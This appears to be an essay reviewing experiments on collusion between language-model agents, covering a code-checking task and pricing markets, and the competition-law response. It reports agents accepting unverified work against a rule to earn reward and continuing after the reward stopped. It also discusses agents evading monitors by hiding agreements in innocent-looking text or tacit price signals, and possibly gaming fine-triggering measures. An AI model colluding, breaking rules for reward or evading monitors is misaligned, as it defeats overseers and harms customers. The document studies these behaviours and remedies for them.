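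The reward gives agents a reason to break the rule. An agent gets 10 points if its verdict matches whether the other agent's work was correct. If that work is correct with probability *p*, accepting earns 10*p* on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − *p*). *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used the same task with a model whose work was right 87% of the time, so accepting earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting earned 1.3. Agents start out following the rule, repeatedly learn that their rejections were wrong, and persuade themselves to accept.

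Cahyono counts an episode as collusive when both agents accept. He let pairs play until this had happened twice, saved their histories, and restarted play from each one under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents accepted in the next few episodes, based on 15 histories per model.

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 83% | 100% | 100% |
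| **Reward stopped, agents not told** | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| **Reward stopped, agents told** | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| **10-point penalty, unexplained** | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| **10-point penalty with an audit message** | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| **One agent replaced, reward stopped** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **One agent replaced, reward continued** | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| **Both memories wiped, reward stopped** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

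The replacement was a fresh copy of the same model with no memory of earlier episodes. Without a reward, it never accepted unverified work, so the pair never colluded. But the agent that stayed still accepted it in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. Telling GPT-6-Luna that it had a new partner made no difference.

When the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept too. Both agents had accepted at least twice within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs did so in every run, with or without an experienced colluder. Collusion still returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer came from another company.

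Cahyono also removed the obstacle itself and told the agents that complete logs could now get through. He then planted faults in Bob's work to test whether Alice would accept it anyway. Across the three models, Alice did so in only 2 of 135 cases. The agents that had colluded before read the logs and used them as soon as they could.

This was a narrow kind of collusion. An agent's reward for accepting didn't depend on whether its partner also accepted, so the pair needed no agreement or threat, and GPT-6-Luna's pairs never made an explicit agreement. When an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether the log had arrived, they told the truth all 60 times, even though their partner lost points as a result.

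### What equilibrium theory gets wrong here

Payoffs explain why agents started colluding, but not why they continued after the reward stopped. Accepting then earned nothing and still broke the rule, so an agent that cared even slightly about the rule should have rejected, and one that didn't care could have done either. The theory gives no reason for experienced agents to behave differently from new ones then, yet new agents never colluded and experienced ones usually did. One Gemini agent accepted after reading that the reward had ended and writing that it was "torn".

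The penalty is a weaker test than it looks because it was exactly as large as the reward for a correct verdict. If the partner's work was right, accepting and rejecting both earned 0. If the work was wrong, accepting earned −10 and rejecting earned 10. A player maximising its expected payoff would therefore always reject, but the work was usually right, so the agents had few chances to see that rejecting could earn more. A larger penalty might have worked better.

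Older pricing algorithms show the opposite problem. *Q-learning* algorithms learn by trial and error which price has earned the most in each situation. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained pairs of them until they captured 70% to 87% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn. They then matched each algorithm with one from a different pair, and prices fell to the competitive level on average. Each pair had learned its own way of punishing price cuts and returning to the high price, and these methods were incompatible. Algorithms that kept learning could collude again, but only after a very long time, as the original training had taken more than two million rounds on average.

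The algorithms stopped colluding because each had learned how to deal with one particular rival. Cahyono's language-model agents continued after the reward had gone because they treated a summary as good enough evidence, whoever sent it. The payoffs didn't explain either outcome, and an analyst who relied on the algorithms' past collusion or the agents' lost reward would have predicted both wrongly.

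Cahyono tried to extend the experiment to pricing but couldn't get a usable test. Fresh GPT-6-Luna sellers set their first prices above the monopoly price, so replacing a colluding seller ended the collusion by pushing prices up. The persistence of collusion in a code-checking task is therefore only weak evidence of how long a price cartel would last.

### Changing what pays

Penalties work best when they depend on what the agent did wrong. A fixed fine is the same whether a cartel charges $39 or $40, so it gives an existing cartel no reason to choose the lower price. Damages that grow with the overcharge give it a reason to charge less. Garra built a regulator on this principle. It subtracted expected damages from the sellers' profits, and prices came close to the competitive level. Adding a third seller, which Garra calls a random entrant, lowered prices further.

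Penalising only the harm can fail when harm is rare. Suppose agents in the checking task earn 1 point for a correct verdict and lose 1 for a wrong one, with an extra penalty λ for accepting bad work. Luo and colleagues show that agents still gain by accepting work without evidence if λ is below (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that a partner is right. The incentive to skip checking therefore grows as partners become more accurate, and the extra penalty has to be above about 11 if they are right 87% of the time and above 36 if they are right 95% of the time.

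Luo and colleagues avoided this by basing a model's training reward on whether it had the evidence. The model lost a point for accepting without the log, lost nothing for rejecting without it, and earned a point for a correct verdict with it. Training cut the collusion rate of Qwen3.6-27B from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0%, with no detectable loss in the quality of its work. The trained model also resisted collusion when its partner was untrained. It still sometimes wrote itself a note relaxing the rule, but after doing so it accepted in the next episode only 9% of the time, compared with 72% before training.

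This needs a program that can check whether the log arrived. That program is easy to write here, but one that can check whether a seller chose a price independently is much harder to write.

### Closing channels and wiping memories

Repairing the channel worked in the checking task because the agents colluded to get around an obstacle. Sellers collude for profit, so there is no such obstacle to remove. Blocking their messages may also not stop collusion that has already begun, since the human sellers who had chatted kept their prices high after the chat ended.

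Once the reward was gone, wiping both agents' memories stopped collusion in all of Cahyono's histories, but removing only part of the memory often didn't. Removing the record of past chat cut joint acceptance to 0% for GPT-6-Luna and 45% for Gemini, but left it at 100% for DeepSeek. Deleting the agents' private reflections left it at 66% for GPT-6-Luna, 90% for Gemini and 100% for DeepSeek.

In a small test with five histories, GPT-6-Luna agents that could remember only their last five episodes gradually stopped colluding as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. An owner could use a rolling limit like this instead of erasing the agents' whole memory, though the agents would also forget whatever else they had learned from the older episodes.

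A firm may not be able to wipe both agents' memories. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, point out that once agents deal with other organisations, no single organisation can control them all. If a shop discovers that its pricing agent has joined a cartel, it can reset its own agent but not its rival's. The reset agent then faces an experienced colluder while collusion is still profitable. Cahyono's pairs often went back to colluding in this situation.

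### Watching messages and watching results

Reading agents' messages is not enough, because they can collude tacitly or hide an agreement in innocent-looking text.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used a program that checked market results for signs that two firms were dividing the market, such as one firm dominating each good. The program sent both firms a notice every round and could fine a firm 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. The share of runs with at least strong collusion fell from 71% to 24%, compared with 69% under a written ban.

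The researchers scored collusion using largely the same measures that triggered fines. The agents may therefore have learned to keep those measures low without necessarily competing. Scoring the firms on what customers paid would be a more convincing test.

Judging collusion from results also requires deciding what a market without collusion looks like, since matching prices alone don't prove it. But when the seller is software, researchers can restart it from an earlier point and change one thing, which nobody can do with a human manager. Garra reports that Fish and colleagues did this by replacing pricing agents' notes with ones expressing worry about price wars, then rerunning the market. Prices rose, which is much stronger evidence of what drove them than the notes alone.

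### Why the law cares whether agents talked

Under competition law, how sellers arrived at a high price usually matters more than the price itself. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between firms that restrict competition. A firm that watches a rival's prices and decides for itself to match them generally breaks neither rule.

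Two kettle shops can both lawfully charge $40 if each chose that price independently, but not if one wrote to the other first. The legal case can therefore depend on a message even if it added little to the price. Lee's Claude sellers captured most of the monopoly gain without communicating, so in most places a prosecutor would have no agreement to point to.

Something similar may already happen in real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by 28% in areas with two competing stations once both used pricing software. Prices didn't change where a station had no local rival, so better price-setting alone doesn't explain the rise. The paper notes that such strategies are legal in most jurisdictions without explicit communication.

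Some researchers want the law to treat tacit collusion by AI agents differently from tacit collusion by people. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion among people only because it is practically unavoidable or impossible to verify, and that this reasoning doesn't apply to AI agents. The fact that an agent can be rerun supports that argument. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) calls the focus on overt communication counterproductive for learning algorithms, which can coordinate without it. But an outright ban on parallel pricing would also stop shops from matching a rival's price cut, which competition law is meant to encourage.

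### Rules and cases on pricing software

Recent American cases have focused on the information that software shares between competitors. The Department of Justice sued RealPage under the Sherman Act, alleging that its software, which recommends rents to landlords, used private information from competing landlords to set rents. Under a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' nonpublic data when the software recommends a rent, according to MLex's *RealPage settles with DOJ, agrees to stop sharing nonpublic pricing data* (2025). The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) adds that RealPage may train its models only on data at least 12 months old.

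Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026) reports that a federal judge issued a consent judgment covering the landlord LivCor. Fortune (2025) reports that California and New York passed laws in October 2025 to restrict rent-setting software, and that Philadelphia and Seattle are among the cities with ordinances against it.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* presents its data experiment as support for the RealPage case, because prices fell when one seller couldn't see the other's past prices. But the experiment hid all of those past prices, including the kind that shops post publicly. The settlement restricts nonpublic information, so AI sellers that can read each other's public prices could still match them.

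### Who has agreed?

Suppose the two shops' agents settle on $40 in a chat that neither owner reads. An agent can't be fined or sent to prison, so it matters whether its agreement counts as the shop's. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors fairly clearly imply that it does. They compare a pricing algorithm to an employee working under the firm's direction, and say that a firm can't escape liability by blaming the algorithm. On that view, the shops have agreed even if neither owner knew about it.

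This makes sense because of owners' incentives. If ignorance were a defence, an owner who wanted high prices would be safest giving the agent a chat channel and never reading the messages.

The employee comparison helps less when nobody can tell whether the agents agreed to collude. An agent can signal with a one-cent price cut, for example, without writing anything. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) warns that when machines communicate through channels people can't follow, people may struggle to distinguish explicit from tacit collusion, or to notice either.

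Holding firms responsible also doesn't settle how to divide the blame. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini tended to lead prices up but earned less than DeepSeek and Claude, which priced a few cents below it. A court that looked for the seller that led prices up might therefore blame a firm that earned less than the ones that followed it.
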